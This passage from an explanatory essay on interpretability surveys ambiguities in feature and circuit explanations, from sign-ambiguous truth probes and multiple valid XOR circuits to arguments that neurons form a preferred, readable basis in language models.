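If we replace every probability p with 1 - p, a probe with zero loss still has zero loss, but it classifies every true statement as false. An imperfect probe's loss can change: probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, and the reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.8, gives 0.02. But this difference depends only on the probabilities, not on which statement is true.

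An unknown sign matters much more here than in the earlier image examples, where a person could look at a few images and name the feature. A lie detector with the wrong sign would classify every lie as truthful, and a method without labels can't rely on a person to check the sign by looking at examples.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues found a larger ambiguity. Let s be +1 for the "yes" statement and -1 for the "no" statement, and let c be +1 if the correct answer is yes and -1 if it is no. The truth of a statement is then the product sc. CCS looks for a feature that changes sign between the two statements. Both sc and sh do this, where h is any other yes/no property of the question. They proved that for every such property, some probe has zero loss. With ten questions, 2^10 = 1,024 answer patterns have zero loss, including the truth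 and its exact opposite.

The theorem allows any probe, but CCS uses a linear one, which would exclude the rivals if linear probes couldn't read sh. But sh is the XOR of "this is the yes statement" and h, and the experiments on LLaMA-2-13B show that linear probes can read such XORs even when they seem useless. CCS also subtracts the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and does the same for the "no" statements. This removes s, but not its XOR with a balanced property.

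Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the problem occurs in practice. They added the word "banana" or "shed" to the end of film reviews, and CCS often learned to separate the reviews by this word instead of by sentiment.

A few labels are enough to determine a probe's sign. If the probe is 90% accurate with the right sign, picking the sign that matches the labels on most of five questions will be correct more than 99% of the time. Choosing among different properties takes more labels. Suppose there are 1,000 incorrect candidates, each of which matches the true property on half of all questions, independently of the others. After ten labels, about one incorrect candidate on average still fits them all, and after twenty there is only about a 0.1% chance that any does.

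This calculation doesn't apply to rivals that match the truth on every question we can label. "What a well-informed person believes" is one such rival, because the labels come from well-informed people. To exclude it, we need questions that well-informed people got wrong and whose right answers we learned later.

### Many explanations of one small network

So far, the dispute has been about single features. A fuller explanation of a network also states how the network combines them, and the usual tests narrow down the combinations even less than they narrow down the features.

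In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes the XOR of two inputs. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in more than one way, such as by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers used the two common strategies in interpretability research to investigate which of these the network used, and where.

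The first strategy starts with a search for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when we remove everything else. This search yielded 85 perfect circuits. Matching logic gates to the behaviour of each neuron in a circuit then gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. In a test called an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, replace part of its activations with those from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

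These totals depend on how we count. Many of the 85 circuits probably share most of their neurons, and a critic could treat them as variants of one circuit. But the two algorithms compute different intermediate quantities, which is enough to show that the test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The researchers also deliberately didn't count two interpretations separately if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1.

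As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction stopped being significant after four gates. This fits the general idea that more tasks leave less freedom, although here the freedom is in how a trained network can be explained rather than in what it learns.

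The researchers also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in a small section at its end. They didn't search a language model, where listing every such circuit would be impossible.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. This is reasonable if control is the goal, but such an explanation can't show that the network works in this way and no other. Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out, and it is hard to justify rejecting an algorithm only because it needs one more neuron.

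We could also make the tests stricter. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a more complicated system, requires an explanation to account for every state of the network, including the parts a circuit leaves out. The researchers think this could help, and they also recommend testing an explanation in several ways. They accept, though, that some behaviour may always have more than one valid explanation. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that describe different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

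### Maps that can fit anything

Stricter causal tests still need a map from activations to the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under mild assumptions.

Suppose a network computes XOR, and one of its layers has a different pattern of activations for each of the four inputs. A flexible map can identify the input from the pattern and output the values that the proposed algorithm's variables would have for that input. To change one of those variables, the map can substitute a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network then appears to match the algorithm perfectly, even though the map, rather than the network, computes the algorithm's variables. The function g can undo any relabelling of the hidden bits because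 it has the same freedom.

Sutter and colleagues also mapped an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence onto language models with random weights. The maps passed every interchange intervention, even though the models couldn't do the task.

Allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do, makes the test much harder to pass, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network represents features linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the assumption there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Linearity also doesn't settle the choice between a and ab, because a linear map can reach both if both are readable.

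A more practical safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper proposes testing every explanation against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. The shuffled version of LLaMA-2-13B was such a test, and it made the XOR result more convincing.

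### Why neurons could supply a preferred basis

All these ambiguities arise because we choose the directions or the map ourselves. We could instead use units that the network's design singles out.

A language model's layers contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each block multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix, applies the same nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are called neurons.

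Without the nonlinear function, we could rotate the middle numbers without changing the output. If the first matrix is W and the second is V, we can replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹ for any rotation R, and the rotation cancels. The nonlinear function prevents this. For example, a ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, -1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, -1) a quarter turn counterclockwise to (1, 1), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, -1) instead of (1, 0).

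- If we apply the ReLU and then rotate by 45 degrees, we get (1, 0) and then (0.71, 0.71).
- If we rotate first, we get (1.41, 0), and the ReLU leaves this unchanged.

Suppose a new middle number is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights m1, m2 and so on, and that applying the ReLU before the sum gives the same result as applying it after. This condition determines which changes of basis remain possible.

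1. Set one old number to -1 and the rest to 0. Applying the ReLU first gives 0. Applying it afterwards gives 0 only if the weight on that number isn't negative, so no weight can be negative.
2. Suppose two weights, m1 and m2, are positive. Set the first old number to 1/m1, the second to -1/m2 and the rest to 0. Their weighted sum is 0, so applying the ReLU afterwards gives 0. Applying it first gives 1.
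3. At most one weight can therefore be positive, and each new number is a positive multiple of one old number.

Only the order and positive scale of the neurons are free. For ReLU neurons even the sign is fixed.

Many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, use a different kind of neuron that multiplies two numbers. One comes from a "gate" that mostly switches the neuron on or off, and the other can be positive or negative. The model's output stays the same if we reverse the signs of both the second number and everything the neuron writes to the rest of the model, so the sign is again arbitrary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" when its activation is negative, which anyone who assumed that only positive activations matter would misread.

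### How much neurons explain

A preferred basis can still be hard to read, because a concept could be spread over thousands of neurons. Many researchers believed concepts were spread this way, so they trained sparse autoencoders. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and without those neurons the preference almost disappeared. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size.

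With an older ranking method, circuits built from the MLP's outputs had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from its neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons' preferred basis explains the difference, since the outputs come after the second matrix and no nonlinear function singles out their coordinates. These tests show that a small circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only one, which was the question with the small XOR networks.

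*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a neuron usually has one main job at each of its two "poles", its positive and negative activations. In the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that earlier researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for arbitrary mixing. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

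Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations we include and on what we count as one job. What we count as one job also affects whether we call the neuron a feature or a combination. Someone who sees only the final neuron might describe it as "contains 'iy' or means 'do it yourself'", which sounds like two features, while someone who followed its training would call it one.

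Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this difficulty by examining a neuron's output instead of what activates it. The "John" neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron's output is the same word both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

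Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much neuron activity matters in a Qwen model that sends each word to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The study also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

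The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Two hundred neurons may therefore explain one grammatical choice, but a complete account of a single prediction would involve far more. The reply also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the words by type. It did not include this check for the model that Goodfire used.

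testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about the choice of text. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron with one job on ordinary text may have another on unusual prompts.

The evidence on practical use is mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

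### Used by the network or present in the world

Even a perfectly readable neuron shows only what one network computes. Two networks can compute the same function with different neurons. For the XOR of two ±1 bits, one network could use

z1z2 = ReLU(z1 + z2) + ReLU(-z1 - z2) - 1,

and another could use

z1z2 = 1 - ReLU(z1 - z2) - ReLU(z2 - z1).

In the first network, one neuron is active when both bits are +1 and the other when both are -1. In the second, each neuron is active when one particular bit is +1 and the other is -1. The nonlinear function rules out rotation in both networks, so each has a definite set of neurons, but the sets differ, and none of the four neurons is z1 or z2.

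Whether the data came from (z1, z2) or from (z1, z1z2) makes no difference to either network. The argument against rotation is about how the network processes its activations, not how its input was produced. To infer the hidden variables from the neurons, we still need an assumption about the tasks, and the functions that are simple for the network must also be simple in those variables.

### Questions to ask about a claimed feature

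| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does "real" mean that the network uses the feature, or that it helped to generate the data? | Two networks can compute the same XOR with different neurons, whatever produced the data. |
| In what ways may the feature differ from the true one? | CCS can't determine the sign of its direction, so it may call every lie true. |
| Would an XOR of the feature with something else pass the same test? | Probes in LLaMA-2-13B read "Alice" XOR "not" almost perfectly. |
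| Did the other features vary in the training data? | A probe for truth trained on statements without "not" did much less well on statements with it. |
| Do the labels include cases where the likely rivals disagree? | No label from a well-informed person separates the truth from what such people believe. |
| Does the method also succeed on a random or shuffled network? | The maps of Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to models that couldn't do the task. |
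| How many other explanations pass? | Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. |
| Does an edit have the predicted effect at several strengths? | Hewitt steered four tasks with one vector at four strengths. |
| What counts as one job, and which activations and texts did the test leave out? | Cammarata's 90% depends on such choices. |
| Does the description cover what the neuron writes, including the sign? | The "John" neuron has unrelated inputs and promotes "John" when its activation is negative. |
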